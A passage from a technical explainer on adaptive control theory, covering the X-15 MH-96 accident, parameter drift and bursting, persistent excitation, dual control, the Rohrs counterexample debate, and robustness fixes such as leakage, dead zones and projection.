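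A simplified version for the X-15's tail surfaces shows why their speed limit mattered. At 26 degrees per second, a swing of 20 degrees takes 0.77 seconds, so a full cycle takes about 1.5 seconds and the surface moves 10 degrees either side of centre. Suppose the command is a smooth wave of the same period that reaches A degrees either side. When A is well above 10, the surface moves at full speed towards the command and reverses only when the two meet, so it lags by an angle φ with

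cos φ = 10/A

The lag is 48 degrees, about an eighth of a cycle, for A = 15 and 60 degrees for A = 20. A larger correction therefore arrives later without moving the surface any further. The growing lag can sustain an oscillation that the same loop would damp if the oscillation were small.

The MH-96 could already tolerate little additional lag. Before the MH-96 first flew on the X-15, engineers found that even the older, low-gain damper could make the horizontal tail vibrate at its structural frequency. The MH-96 had much higher gains, so they added a deep filter to block that frequency. NASA reported that the filter's delay caused sustained oscillations, and that the engineers reached an acceptable compromise only by lowering the range of gains.

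A fixed controller with the same filter, actuators and high gain would oscillate too, but nobody would choose that gain for a fixed controller flying in dense air. The gain was that high at 10:34:37 because the gain changer had raised it during the spin and then failed to lower it. Thompson and Welsh therefore seem to have the balance right. They held that the loss could not be attributed solely to the adaptive concept, and that faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final failure. They also held that adaptation "cannot be absolved", since it was supposed to work despite such practical limits.

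The electrical fault is weaker evidence against adaptation in general. It came from a wingtip experiment outside the control loop, and it did most of its damage because the designers had made the thrusters depend on the gain. An adaptive controller with a separate switch for the thrusters would have kept them available.

Adams could also have switched the MH-96 off. The procedure called for disengaging it when he took direct control of the thrusters at 10:33:05, and the evidence indicates he forgot. Barshi and colleagues think switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation. But this safeguard depended on Adams remembering the step when he had an extremely high workload and no warning that the gains were wrong.

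The accident is also weak evidence on whether adaptive control was more dangerous than fixed gains. The three X-15s made 199 flights, 65 of them with the MH-96, and one pilot died. If every flight had carried the same risk, the chance that the fatal one was in the adaptive aircraft would still have been about one in three.

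## Parameter drift and bursting after long quiet operation

Adams's X-15 broke up less than five minutes after launch, but other adaptive controllers have run well for days before failing. Parameter drift, a slow change in the learned parameters that does not show up in the visible error, can cause such a delay. Drift can lead to bursting, a sudden oscillation that follows long quiet operation and then dies away.

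### A parameter that grows while the error shrinks

The stability proof for the one-variable plant of the 1960s assumed that nothing disturbs it. Set that plant's unknown constant and the adaptation gain to 1, and add a disturbance d, such as wind:

dx/dt = x + u + d, with u = −θx and dθ/dt = x²

The controller still has to hold x at zero, and without the disturbance any θ above 1 does this. In their textbook *Robust Adaptive Control* (1996), Ioannou and Sun start the system at x = 1 and θ = 5, well inside the stable range, and apply

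d = (1+t)^(−1/5) · [5 − (1+t)^(−1/5) − 0.4·(1+t)^(−6/5)]

The solution is exact:

x = (1+t)^(−2/5) and θ = 5·(1+t)^(1/5)

Differentiating θ gives (1+t)^(−4/5), which is x², as the adaptation rule requires.

| Time | Disturbance d | Error x | Parameter θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 1 | 5 |
| 31 seconds | 2.2 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 17 minutes | 1.2 | 0.06 | 20 |
| 28 hours | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 |

The disturbance and the error both decay to zero, while θ grows without limit. The rule raises θ whenever x is not zero, whether the cause is a low θ or a disturbance, and it never lowers θ. A larger θ also makes x smaller, so the controller performs better as θ grows.

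The Lyapunov function shows where the old proof breaks. With V = ½·[x² + (θ − 2)²], the disturbance adds one term to the rate of change:

dV/dt = −x² + x·d

V now rises whenever x lies between zero and d, that is, when the error is smaller than the disturbance. A good controller keeps the error in this range. In this example, d is always at least 3.6 times x.

For any x, dV/dt is at most d²/4, so V stays bounded if the integral of d² over all time is finite. A gust that ends soon enough therefore does no lasting harm. Karafyllis and Krstic (2024) derive the same condition for a slightly more elaborate controller in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*. The textbook disturbance violates this condition because d shrinks only in inverse proportion to the fifth root of time, which makes the integral of d² infinite.

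Most real disturbances do not fade. If d stays at 1, x settles near 1/(θ − 1), so θ − 1 grows roughly with the cube root of time. Starting from 5, θ reaches about 23 after an hour and 222 after six weeks. A disturbance that averages zero also raises θ, because the rule squares the error. Karafyllis and Krstic simulated one that swung between −2 and 2 every two seconds, and their adapted gain kept rising.

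Sensor noise has the same effect. In *Lyapunov-Based Output-Feedback Adaptive Stabilization of Minimum Phase Second-Order Systems*, Sane, Bernstein and Sussmann simulated an unstable plant under the rule dk/dt = y² and added two small sine waves to the measurement. The output stayed bounded, but the gain k diverged. In *Disturbance instabilities in an adaptive system* (1984), Riedle, Cyr and Kokotovic showed that a disturbance that is constant nearly all the time can still drive an adaptive system's resting point to infinity if the disturbance keeps switching occasionally.

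Adding parameters does not prevent drift either. Karafyllis, Krstic and Aslanidis (2024), in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems*, simulated a plant modelled on wing rock, an unwanted rolling oscillation in aircraft. Under a persistent disturbance, a standard adaptive controller with four parameters regulated the output very well, but its parameters grew without bound.

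This growth would be harmless here if the plant's equations were exact, but with a real actuator the loop becomes unstable when θ exceeds a limit. With the slow actuator of the earlier example (two successive lags of 0.1 seconds), the limit for this plant is 16.2. Under the textbook disturbance, θ reaches this limit after about six minutes, when x is below a tenth of its starting value and still falling.

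A fixed controller with θ = 5 would have stayed stable indefinitely under the same disturbance, although after 28 hours its error would be about 12 times as large as the adaptive controller's. Kokotovic and colleagues described this kind of slow instability as a new phenomenon that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

Engineers have worked on the problem for decades. Annaswamy and Fradkov list Egardt's 1979 book on the stability of adaptive controllers among the early work on robustness to disturbances and neglected dynamics. *Partial-State Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control For Strict-Feedback Systems* (2026) takes a method designed to prevent drift and extends it to plants with a state that the controller cannot measure.

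### A week of good behaviour, then an oscillation

The runaway θ needed a disturbance that kept pushing it the same way. With two or more parameters, weaker causes are enough, because some combinations of parameters may have no effect on anything the controller measures. Anderson recounts reports of adaptive systems that ran well for about a week and then began to oscillate. His explanation, from 1985, needs only a plant with two unknown constants:

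dy/dt + c·y = b·u

The controller estimates b and c as b̂ and ĉ, and treats the estimates as correct. It has to bring the output y to a target r, and d now stands for the desired bandwidth, the rate at which y should approach the target. The control is

u = [ĉ·y − d·(y − r)]/b̂

With correct estimates, this gives dy/dt = −d·(y − r), as intended.

When the target stays constant, y settles and dy/dt becomes zero. The plant's equation reduces to c·y = b·u, so the controller can learn only the ratio b/c. If b and c are both 1, the estimates (1, 1), (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.1, −0.1) all fit the measurements exactly. The cruise control had the same problem on a long steady drive.

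For any pair of estimates with the right ratio, the closed loop obeys

dy/dt = −(bd/b̂)·(y − r)

The multiplier −bd/b̂ is the closed-loop pole. A deviation from the target dies away if the pole is negative and grows if it is positive. With b = 1, d = 5 and b̂ = 1, the pole is at −5 and a deviation halves every 0.14 seconds. If b̂ is instead −0.1, the pole is at +50 and a deviation doubles every 0.014 seconds. As long as y is exactly on target, the two controllers send the same command and have zero error.

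Small disturbances, sensor noise and rounding errors move the estimates. If they change the ratio of b̂ to ĉ, the estimator corrects the resulting prediction error. But moving b̂ and ĉ together along the line of equally good fits produces no prediction error, so these displacements accumulate. When they are random, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time. The distance after one day is about 38 per cent of the distance after seven, so a controller can pass a one-day test and still fail within a week.

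Even a positive estimate can cause trouble if it is too small. At b̂ = 0.1 the pole is at −50, ten times as fast as the designer intended. With the slow actuator in the loop and c = 1, the system becomes unstable once b̂ falls below about 0.2.

An estimator that gives all its data equal weight responds less and less to new measurements, and eventually cannot follow a plant that changes. Designers therefore often discount old data by a fixed factor at each step, but this gradually removes whatever protection the estimator got from the presumably varied signals at startup. With a factor of 0.99, a measurement taken 1,000 steps ago counts for less than one twenty-thousandth of a new one. In a standard least-squares estimator, discounting also makes the estimates more sensitive in any direction the new data do not cover. After 1,000 uninformative steps, the sensitivity in that direction is about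 23,000 times as high, and a small disturbance can move the estimates a long way at once.

The oscillation ends because it produces the data needed to correct the estimates. Suppose both estimates have reached −0.1, the target is 1, and a small disturbance puts y at 1.04. The controller computes u = 3.04. According to its estimates, y should now fall at 0.2 per second, but the real output rises at 2 per second. This measurement gives a new equation, 3.04·b̂ − 1.04·ĉ = 2. Before the disturbance, any pair with b̂ = ĉ fit the data. Only the true pair, (1, 1), satisfies both equations.

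As the deviation grows, the prediction error also grows, and the estimates move faster. Once the estimates are close enough to the true values, the loop is stable again, the oscillation dies away and the signals become constant. The estimates can then start to drift again, and the next burst may come after another long quiet interval.

The size of the burst depends on how quickly the estimator responds. With the pole at +50, a deviation of 0.04 would grow to 40 in 0.14 seconds if nothing limited it. A plant that cannot withstand such a swing will be damaged before the estimates recover.

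The estimates do not always recover. *Parameter drift instability in disturbance-free adaptive systems* (Lawrence, Sethares and Ren, 1993) gives examples in which the parameters grow without bound even though the systems have no disturbances. The instability arises from violating ideal assumptions such as the strictly positive real condition. These examples contradict some researchers' conjecture that a self-stabilising mechanism would keep an adaptive system bounded overall even where it was locally unstable, because hidden drift bypasses that mechanism.

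### How much variation the parameters need

Persistent excitation, the requirement that the incoming signals stay varied enough, rules out the line of equally good fits. To state it precisely, collect the signals that multiply the unknown parameters in a vector φ, called the regressor. For Anderson's plant, φ = (u, −y). The regressor is persistently exciting if there is a window length T and a positive number α such that, for every starting time t,

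∫ φ(τ)·φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ α·I, integrated from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix. The inequality is between matrices, and it means the following. Choose any change to the parameters, w, of length 1. At each moment this change would alter the prediction by wᵀφ. The square of that alteration, added up over the window, must come to at least α. No change to the parameters can then go unnoticed for longer than T.

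At any moment the measurements test only one direction in parameter space, so the signals must point in different directions during the window to test the others. Anderson's plant at rest has u = y = 1 and φ = (1, −1) throughout. Changing both estimates by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged, so the change can't be detected however long the window is.

The condition also has to hold in every window with the same α, so signals that vary only at start-up or that fade do not satisfy it. In the textbook drift example, the regressor is x, which never reaches zero, but the total of x² over a window of fixed length shrinks towards zero as time passes.

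Variation in the output can also be uninformative if the controller causes all of the variation in the command. Suppose the target is zero and the controller is temporarily fixed at u = −4y. Disturbances may change y a great deal, but u always changes in proportion, and between disturbances the output follows dy/dt = −(c + 4b)·y. The data therefore determine only c + 4b. If the true values are b = 1 and c = 1, then b = 0.5 and c = 3 fit equally well.

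For a linear plant, engineers can calculate how many frequencies the command needs. A sine wave can determine two parameters, because the response shows how much the plant magnifies and delays the wave. A constant signal can determine only one. A controller with ten parameters to learn therefore needs a command with at least five frequencies.

An input can meet the count and still produce very slow learning. For Anderson's plant with b = c = 1, a single sine wave is enough in principle. But a wave that repeats every 63 seconds is so slow that y almost keeps up with u, and the two estimates can still move together with little effect on the predictions. Compared with a wave of the same amplitude that repeats every 6.3 seconds, it provides about one-fortieth of the excitation in the direction each excites least. Under slow adaptation, errors in that direction therefore take nearly forty times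 as long to disappear.

With persistent excitation, the parameters converge to their true values in the standard disturbance-free problems. Annaswamy and Fradkov add that persistent excitation prevents bursting and makes the system robust to disturbances, because every parameter error then produces a prediction error that the adaptive law uses to correct it. Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021) prove parameter convergence under the same condition for a controller that combines adaptation with reinforcement learning, in *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches*, and they also say the benefit is avoiding bursting.

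The signals a controller receives may determine only some combinations of parameters. *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) gives an update rule for this case. The part of the parameter error that can be determined from the data converges exponentially to zero. The rest stays constant, which is safer than drifting but leaves that error uncorrected.

### Good control removes the data that learning needs

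The designer can create excitation only through signals from outside the loop, mainly the command r. A regulator's job is to hold an output constant, so r is fixed. The better the regulator works, the less its signals vary and the less it can learn about the plant. For example, a paper machine that produces sheets of perfectly even thickness gives its adaptive controller very little information.

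Feldbaum's idea of dual control treats this as a single problem, in which each command both moves the plant and produces data. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a plant that moves in steps:

next x = a·x + b·u + noise

The target is zero, a is known, and the controller has only an estimate μ of b, with variance σ². One option is to act as though the estimate were correct. If control effort costs nothing, the command is then u = −a·x/μ. A cautious controller instead minimises the expected squared error at the next step, which gives

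u = −a·μ·x/(μ² + σ²)

The cautious command shrinks as uncertainty about b grows. In one step, a command u reduces the variance of the estimate from σ² to σ²·Q/(u²σ² + Q), where Q is the noise variance, so a small command reduces it only slightly.

Take a = 1, x = 1, μ = 1, Q = 1 and a very uncertain b, with σ² = 99.

| | Acts as though the estimate were correct | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Command u | −1 | −0.01 |
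| Expected squared error after the step | 100 | 2 |
| Variance of b after the step | 0.99 | 98 |

The first controller learns almost everything about b as a side effect, but its expected squared error is fifty times as large. The cautious controller learns almost nothing, so at the next step its estimate of b is nearly as uncertain as before, and it again does almost nothing. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, and as σ² grows it can stop both action and learning entirely.

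Caution of this kind is optimal if only the next step counts. Klenske and Hennig computed the expected loss for each possible first command in a two-step problem and found that it was lowest at nonzero commands on either side of zero. Deliberately disturbing the system at the first step improved the second command enough to outweigh the disturbance. Finding the best balance over a longer period is practically impossible for most plants, because each possible command changes what the controller will know at every later step. Engineers therefore use approximations, such as adding a small test signal to the command, which keeps the data informative but makes regulation slightly worse.

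## Rohrs' counterexample and the argument it started

By 1980 several groups had published complete stability proofs for adaptive controllers. In 1982 Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues at MIT argued in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that these controllers would probably become unstable on real plants. They concluded that no engineer could use the controllers with confidence in a practical design. Charles Rohrs had just completed his doctorate on the subject, and Lena Valavani had co-written one of the stability proofs that the paper called into question.

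They argued that every physical plant has unmodelled dynamics at high enough frequencies, and that trying to model them all is futile. They also argued that no one can completely isolate a plant from unknown disturbances, such as the 60-hertz hum of mains electricity, though these may be small. A fixed linear controller has to cope with both problems, but disturbances don't affect whether it is stable. In an adaptive loop, stability can depend on the command and the disturbance.

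### The test system

The plant in most of the simulations was

y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] · u

The designer knows only that the plant has the form of the first factor. The design omits the second factor, which is well damped and settles in about 0.4 seconds, while the first has a time constant of one second. The reference model is 3/(s + 3).

The controller, u = θ₁·r − θ₂·y, and the adaptation rule are the same as in the cruise control, with an adaptation gain of 1. Without the omitted part, the plant would match the model exactly at θ₁ = 1.5 and θ₂ = 1. The simulations started nearby, at θ₁ = 1.14 and θ₂ = 0.65.

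With the omitted part included and the parameters held fixed, the loop is stable by the Routh criterion for any θ₂ between −0.5 and 17. A fixed controller with the ideal settings would therefore have a wide safety margin, since θ₂ could reach 17 times its ideal value before the loop became unstable.

### What the simulations showed

The journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), reports six runs. The disturbance is added to the plant's output, so it also enters the measurement the controller uses.

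| Command | Disturbance | Seconds plotted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t) | None | 20 | The output oscillation and both parameters grow steadily, then everything diverges |
| 0.3 + 2 sin(8t) | None | 20 | No instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin(16.1t) | 72 | Unstable, as the explanation of the first run predicts |
| 2 | 0.5 sin(8t) | 560 | The output seems to settle into a steady oscillation while θ₂ drifts until the loop is unstable |
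| 0 | 3 | 1,120 | The output settles for a long time with a constant error while θ₂ drifts until the loop is unstable |
| 2 | 0.1 sin(8t) | 560 | θ₂ drifts more slowly, but the loop fails at about the same time |

The last run used a slower and less damped omitted part, 100/(s² + 8s + 100), so a smaller drift in θ₂ was enough to cause instability.

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's output lags the command by exactly half a cycle, making it an upside-down copy of the command. The part of the plant the designer modelled contributes 86 degrees of this lag, and the omitted part contributes the other 94. Feeding back a multiple of an upside-down wave changes its size but not its timing, so the half-cycle lag occurs at the same frequency for every θ₂ in the stable range. At that frequency, the output wave is θ₁/(17 − θ₂) times the size of the command.

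In the first run, this inversion makes the adaptation rule adjust the parameters in the wrong direction, as the MIT rule did when its plant lagged too far. Averaging shows that θ₁ at first rises by about 0.18 per second, which enlarges the inverted wave and makes θ₁ rise faster. θ₂ also rises, which shrinks 17 − θ₂ and enlarges the wave further. Rohrs and colleagues noted that the violent instability began while the parameters were still well inside the range where the linearised equations are stable.

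Rohrs and his colleagues traced both kinds of failure to what they called infinite-gain operators. The adaptation multiplies the error by a signal from the loop, integrates the product to get a parameter, and multiplies the parameter by the signal again to form the command. If the error and the signal contain sine waves of the same frequency, their product usually has a constant part, and the integral of that constant part grows as long as the waves last. A small, bounded error can therefore produce an arbitrarily large parameter. At 16.1 radians per second, the resulting command also reinforces the error. At other frequencies, the error may stay small, but the parameter keeps drifting.

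The fifth run is simple enough to check by hand. With no command, the measured output settles at d/(1 + 2θ₂), where d is the constant disturbance, and the adaptation rule becomes

dθ₂/dt = d²/(1 + 2θ₂)²

For d = 3, θ₂ reaches 17 after about 800 seconds. The time is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so a disturbance of 0.3 takes 22 hours and one of 0.03 takes three months. Rohrs and colleagues stressed that any persistent disturbance, however small, would eventually make the loop fail.

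Instability can take a very long time to develop, though. The 1982 paper had reported instability from a constant disturbance of three millionths, but by this calculation a disturbance that small would take about 25 million years to cause it. Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic found errors in the original simulations, and Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) thanked them in a corrected report that used the much larger disturbances in the table. The correction didn't invalidate either mechanism, but it removed the evidence that almost any disturbance would quickly make a controller unstable.

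### A true theorem about a different plant

The simulations did not contradict the stability theorems, because Rohrs' plant violated their assumptions. The proofs required the designer to know the plant's relative degree, which is the number of times one must differentiate the output before the command appears in the equation. The designer's first-order model has a relative degree of one, while the complete plant has a relative degree of three. The theorems also assumed no disturbances.

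The simulations refuted the belief that a controller proved stable for the ideal plant would also be stable for a nearly ideal one. Engineers had good reason to expect this from experience with fixed linear controllers, where a stable loop always tolerates some modelling error. The proofs for adaptive controllers guaranteed no such tolerance. Designers also cannot measure a plant's exact relative degree, because another small lag may always lie beyond the frequencies they test.

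Brian Anderson, who included this case in his review of adaptive control's failures, objected that Rohrs and colleagues had gone on to treat a sufficient condition for stability as a necessary one. A loop that violates the strictly positive real condition, which limits lag to 90 degrees, may still be stable. In the second run, for example, the lag at 8 radians per second was 133 degrees, and no instability appeared.

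The infinite-gain argument has a similar gap. An ordinary cruise control contains an integrator, which also has infinite gain because a constant input makes its output grow forever. But the cruise control is stable because feedback removes the constant error before the integral becomes large. Whether an infinite-gain element causes instability depends on the rest of the loop.

Anderson's objection is right about the general inference, but it does not refute the evidence from the runs in which a disturbance made θ₂ drift. Whether instability was "likely" on a physical system depended on which commands and disturbances it would be subject to, and six simulations could not determine that.

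### Åström's explanation

Åström was among the first to reply, in *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control* (1983), and his commentary accompanied the 1985 journal article. He accepted the simulations but thought the infinite-gain argument missed an important part of the problem. He considered it decisive whether the incoming signals determined the parameters, and whether they did so at frequencies where the model was accurate.

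Under a constant command, Rohrs' plant matches the model whenever θ₁ = θ₂ + 0.5, so disturbances can make the parameters drift along this line until θ₂ reaches 17.

Under a sine wave, only one pair of settings matches the model exactly. At frequency w it is

θ₁ = 3(259 − w²)/458  and  θ₂ = (548 + 28w²)/458

At w = 8 this gives 1.28 and 5.1, well inside the stable range. At w = 16.1 it gives 0 and 17, exactly on the stability limit, and for faster waves the matching θ₂ is beyond that limit. A command at 16.1 radians per second is therefore informative in the usual sense, but it drives the controller towards settings where the loop fails.

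So each instability had an identifiable cause. The constant commands provided too little excitation, and the fast sine wave excited the system at a frequency where the model was wrong. Åström proposed using a command with enough low-frequency variation to outweigh noise and high-frequency signals. He admitted it was fair to ask whether a designer may assume anything about the command. His advice for when the designer cannot, which he summed up as "don't fit a model to bad data", was to monitor the excitation and, when it is poor, either add a test signal or switch off the adaptation.

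By then the two sides had moved closer together. Rohrs and colleagues acknowledged in the 1985 article that sufficient excitation might overcome some of the problems, but warned that it had to be mainly at low frequencies and that the resulting margin for modelling error could be extremely small. They also rejected filtering, an easier remedy, because filtering the plant's output did not fix the basic problem and filtering the error only lowered the frequency at which a command became dangerous.

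### The controllers that worked

Critics could also point to adaptive controllers already in service. Åström listed products from Leeds and Northrup in 1981, ASEA in 1982 and Foxboro in 1984, and more than 4,000 dialysis systems from the Swedish company Gambro. By 1989 some adaptive systems had been running for over ten years.

These products are good evidence that adaptive control can work on physical plants, but weaker evidence for the published algorithms, because they contained more than those algorithms. Most needed the user to provide prior information, such as the plant's time scale, and some manufacturers added a preliminary tuning mode to obtain it. Several industrial controllers relied on automatic tuning, and Åström observed that continuous adaptation was not always necessary. In special-purpose systems, designers knew enough about the plant to build safety networks around the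 adaptation.

The 1985 article took account of this difference by limiting its conclusion to algorithms implemented directly as published, and it raised the question of how the systems in actual use differed from them. The 1982 paper had rejected the algorithms as serious practical alternatives to other methods, but the 1985 article allowed them where the designer could guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a known stable backup controller or adding other "safety nets".

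Two of the challengers, Rohrs and Stein, then worked on the question with their critic, Åström. In *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985), they pointed out that most successful applications measured the plant relatively slowly. For example, a controller that samples Rohrs' plant every half second gives the omitted part time to settle between measurements, so the first-order model is nearly correct at each sample. The drawback is limited bandwidth. The controller cannot respond to anything that happens within half a second, which might be acceptable in a paper mill but not in a fighter aircraft.

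In his commentary, Åström thanked Rohrs for "sticking your neck out" against the adaptive control establishment and credited the dispute with inspiring much of the work on robustness.

### What a stability theorem had to cover afterwards

The theorems of 1980 guaranteed that the tracking error would go to zero if the designer's assumptions held exactly. Later theorems allow the assumptions to be wrong by a stated amount but guarantee less. *Robust Adaptive Control* (1984), an early example, modifies the adaptation rule for a plant with stable unmodelled dynamics and proves that all signals stay bounded and that the tracking error settles into a bounded region, though not necessarily to zero. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two broad ways to get such results. One keeps the old rule and requires persistently exciting commands, and the other changes the rule.

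In 1988, Cusumano and Poolla solved the general problem of designing an adaptive controller with finite closed-loop gain, according to *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021). But their upper bound on the gain grew so fast with the uncertainty in the plant that the theorem guaranteed only negligible robustness.

A usable guarantee for Rohrs' own plant came later, when Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that every signal stays bounded for any bounded command if the controller never lets θ₂ exceed a suitable limit. They set the limit at 16.7, just below the point of instability, and fixed θ₁ at 1.5. Under the command from Rohrs' first run, the system stayed bounded, but it became unstable when they removed the limit. With the limit in place and a constant command of 10, the system also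 stayed bounded but never settled, and θ₂ kept moving in and out of the region near its limit.

The proof applies only to omitted dynamics that leave the loop stable when θ₂ is held at its limit. The designer no longer has to know these dynamics exactly, but does have to know how much feedback the loop can have before they make it unstable.

Current theorems make this allowance explicit even for nonlinear plants. In *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026), the plant's next output is the modelled response plus random noise plus an unmodelled term η, which may be as large as

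|η| ≤ δ·(1 + size of recent outputs + size of recent commands)

The stability guarantee holds for δ up to some threshold δ₀. If the model is a neural network, η includes the difference between the network and the real plant. A larger network can reduce this difference, but it may also make the loop more sensitive and so lower δ₀. How δ₀ depends on the network's design is an open question.

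## Repairs that limit how parameters move

Drift of the kind Rohrs and his colleagues simulated is possible because the update law lets the parameters go as far as the data push them. Annaswamy and Fradkov list more than a dozen papers from 1979 to 1992 that tried to make adaptive controllers robust, many of them by changing the law. Each change has a cost, which is easy to calculate for the one-variable drift example:

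dx/dt = x − θx + d  and  dθ/dt = x²

As before, d is the disturbance, and θ must stay above 1, and below 16.2 with the slow actuator in the loop. The table shows where the loop ends up under each law, starting from x = 1 and θ = 5.

| Repair | dθ/dt | θ when d = 1 | x when d = 1 | x when d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x² | Grows without limit | Shrinks towards 0 | 0 |
| Sigma-modification | x² − 0.01θ | 5.3 | 0.23 | 0.1 |
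| e-modification | x² − 0.01·abs(x)·θ | 10.5 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Dead zone | x² if x is outside ±0.2, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Normalisation | x²/(1 + x²) | Grows without limit | Shrinks towards 0 | 0 |
| Projection | x² until θ reaches 10, then 0 | 10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Adaptation off | 0 | 5 | 0.25 | 0 |

### Leakage

Sigma-modification, which Ioannou and Kokotovic introduced, adds a term that constantly pulls the parameter back toward a preset value, here zero. Engineers also call it leakage. The pull grows with θ, so at some point it balances the push from the disturbance. The Lyapunov function from the drift example, V = ½·[x² + (θ − 2)²], now satisfies

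dV/dt = −x² + x·d − 0.01·θ·(θ − 2) ≤ −0.01·V + d²/2 + 0.02

V therefore falls whenever it exceeds 50d² + 2, which keeps both x and θ bounded. The designer only needs to know that the disturbance has some limit, not how large the disturbance will be.

The guarantee is weaker when there are unmodelled dynamics. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* gives conditions under which the errors of a modified controller converge exponentially to a small residual set. The starting points for which this holds depend on how fast the unmodelled dynamics are, and they include every starting point only in the limit as those dynamics become infinitely fast.

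Under the textbook disturbance that drove θ to 50 in 28 hours, the leaky controller keeps θ from exceeding 9. But after 28 hours its error x is 0.19, worse than the 0.12 that a fixed controller with θ = 5 would have.

The leak also continues when there is no disturbance. θ then falls to 1, where the feedback only just cancels the plant's own growth. Equilibrium there requires x² = 0.01θ, so x settles at 0.1 instead of 0. The loop approaches this equilibrium in a lightly damped oscillation with a period of 44 seconds and an amplitude that halves every 139 seconds.

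The loop bursts before it gets that far. From x = 1 and θ = 5, x drops almost to zero within seconds, and θ leaks away because x is too small to push it back up. After nearly three minutes θ falls below 1 and the plant becomes unstable, but x is by then so small that its growth is not noticeable for several more minutes. About eight and a half minutes after the start, x shoots up to 0.97. This pushes θ to almost 2, x collapses, and the leak begins again. The next burst comes about two and a half minutes later and reaches about 0.6. Later bursts are smaller and closer together, until they merge into the oscillation around 0.1.

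In these equations x falls below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ between the start and the first burst, which no physical plant would do. A constant disturbance of 0.001 keeps x from getting so small, brings the first burst forward to just over three minutes, and reduces its size to about 0.2. Anderson and Dehghani (2007), in *Historical, generic and current challenges of adaptive control*, count bursting among the problems that engineers now understand and can mitigate. Leakage prevents the slow drift that leads to Anderson's kind of burst. In this example, though, the leak itself causes the bursts, because it removes feedback that the plant needs and the controller doesn't replace that feedback while the signal is quiet.

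Weaker leakage reduces the offset but allows more drift. With a leak of 0.0001θ, x settles at 0.01 when there is no disturbance. A constant disturbance of 1 would then take θ to 22, beyond the actuator's limit of 16.2.

A better choice of preset value avoids this trade-off. If the law is

dθ/dt = x² − 0.01·(θ − 5)

then without a disturbance θ returns to 5 and x goes to zero, with no offset and no repeated bursts. The same is true for any preset value above 1. Leakage toward zero caused trouble because a controller with θ = 0 does not stabilise this plant. Leakage toward a working controller is much safer, but the designer has to have one. Annaswamy and Fradkov note a parallel between modified adaptive laws and regularisation in machine learning, where a penalty discourages large weights, and AI developers who penalise departures from a starting model are likewise choosing a preset value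 other than zero.

Narendra and Annaswamy's e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so the leak fades as the error does. From the usual start, θ stays at about 5.1 and x goes to zero. The loop can also rest at x = 0.01 and θ = 1, but it ends there only if it starts very close to that point. As with sigma-modification, the designer does not need to know the size of the disturbance.

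However, the leak fades only if the error does. Under a constant disturbance of 0.001, x² is smaller than the leak, and θ falls from 5 to 2 in about two and a half days. The loop loses most of its stability margin while the error remains tiny. In *A New Leakage Term in the Adaptive Law*, Blažič, Matko and Škrjanc proposed a different signal-dependent leak and proved global stability for plants with unmodelled dynamics and disturbances. They describe their law as less conservative than sigma-modification.

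### Dead zones and normalisation

A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small enough that a disturbance could have caused it. With a threshold of 0.2, the textbook disturbance raises θ exactly as before for the first 55 seconds. Then x falls below 0.2 and θ stays at 11.2 permanently, safely under the actuator's limit.

The designer has to know how large the disturbance can be. Under a constant disturbance d, θ rises until x = d/(θ − 1) reaches the threshold, which happens at θ = 1 + d/0.2. With a disturbance of 1, θ stops at 6. With a disturbance of 4, it would have to reach 21, and the loop with the actuator would fail before then. Widening the zone to 0.3 lowers the 21 to 14.3, but the controller then does not adapt to any error up to 0.3, even when a badly chosen θ causes the error and more adaptation would reduce it.

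Normalisation, the remedy for large commands under the MIT rule, hardly affects slow drift, because x²/(1 + x²) is almost the same as x² when x is small. It helps when signals are large, because it limits how fast the parameter can move. In the earlier example of a plant with a = 3, a start at x = 7 and θ = 0 took θ to 10.6, past the limit of 9.8 that the actuator imposed there. Under the normalised law, the quantity

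(θ − 3)² + ln(1 + x²)

stays constant in the ideal equations, so θ ends at 6.6, well within the limit.

But the plant is unstable until θ reaches 3, and θ can now rise by at most 1 per second. In those three seconds x grows to more than 600, compared with a peak of 7.6 under the original law. Normalisation is therefore a poor choice for a plant that may start out unstable and cannot survive a large excursion. The slower response does much less harm to a plant that starts out stable, such as the one the MIT rule destabilised when the pilot's command doubled.

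### Projection

Projection keeps the parameters inside a set that the designer chooses in advance. The original update law applies unchanged inside the set, but at the edge the controller discards any part of an update that points outward.

With a cap of 10, θ follows the textbook solution for 31 seconds, reaches 10 and stops. The loop is safe with the slow actuator, and if the disturbance ends, x goes to zero. After 28 hours of the textbook disturbance, the error is 0.05, less than half the fixed controller's error.

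A cap of 0.8 would also stop the drift, but the plant's dynamics would then be dx/dt = 0.2x + d at best. Even without a disturbance, x would keep doubling every 3.5 seconds. Projection keeps the parameter in the set, which helps only if the set contains a value that stabilizes the plant.

If it does, the Lyapunov argument survives. Let θ* be a value that works, as in the earlier proofs. The parameter term in V changes at the rate (θ − θ*)·dθ/dt. When θ is at its cap of 10, projection replaces dθ/dt = x² with zero, which changes the rate by

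−(10 − θ*)·x²

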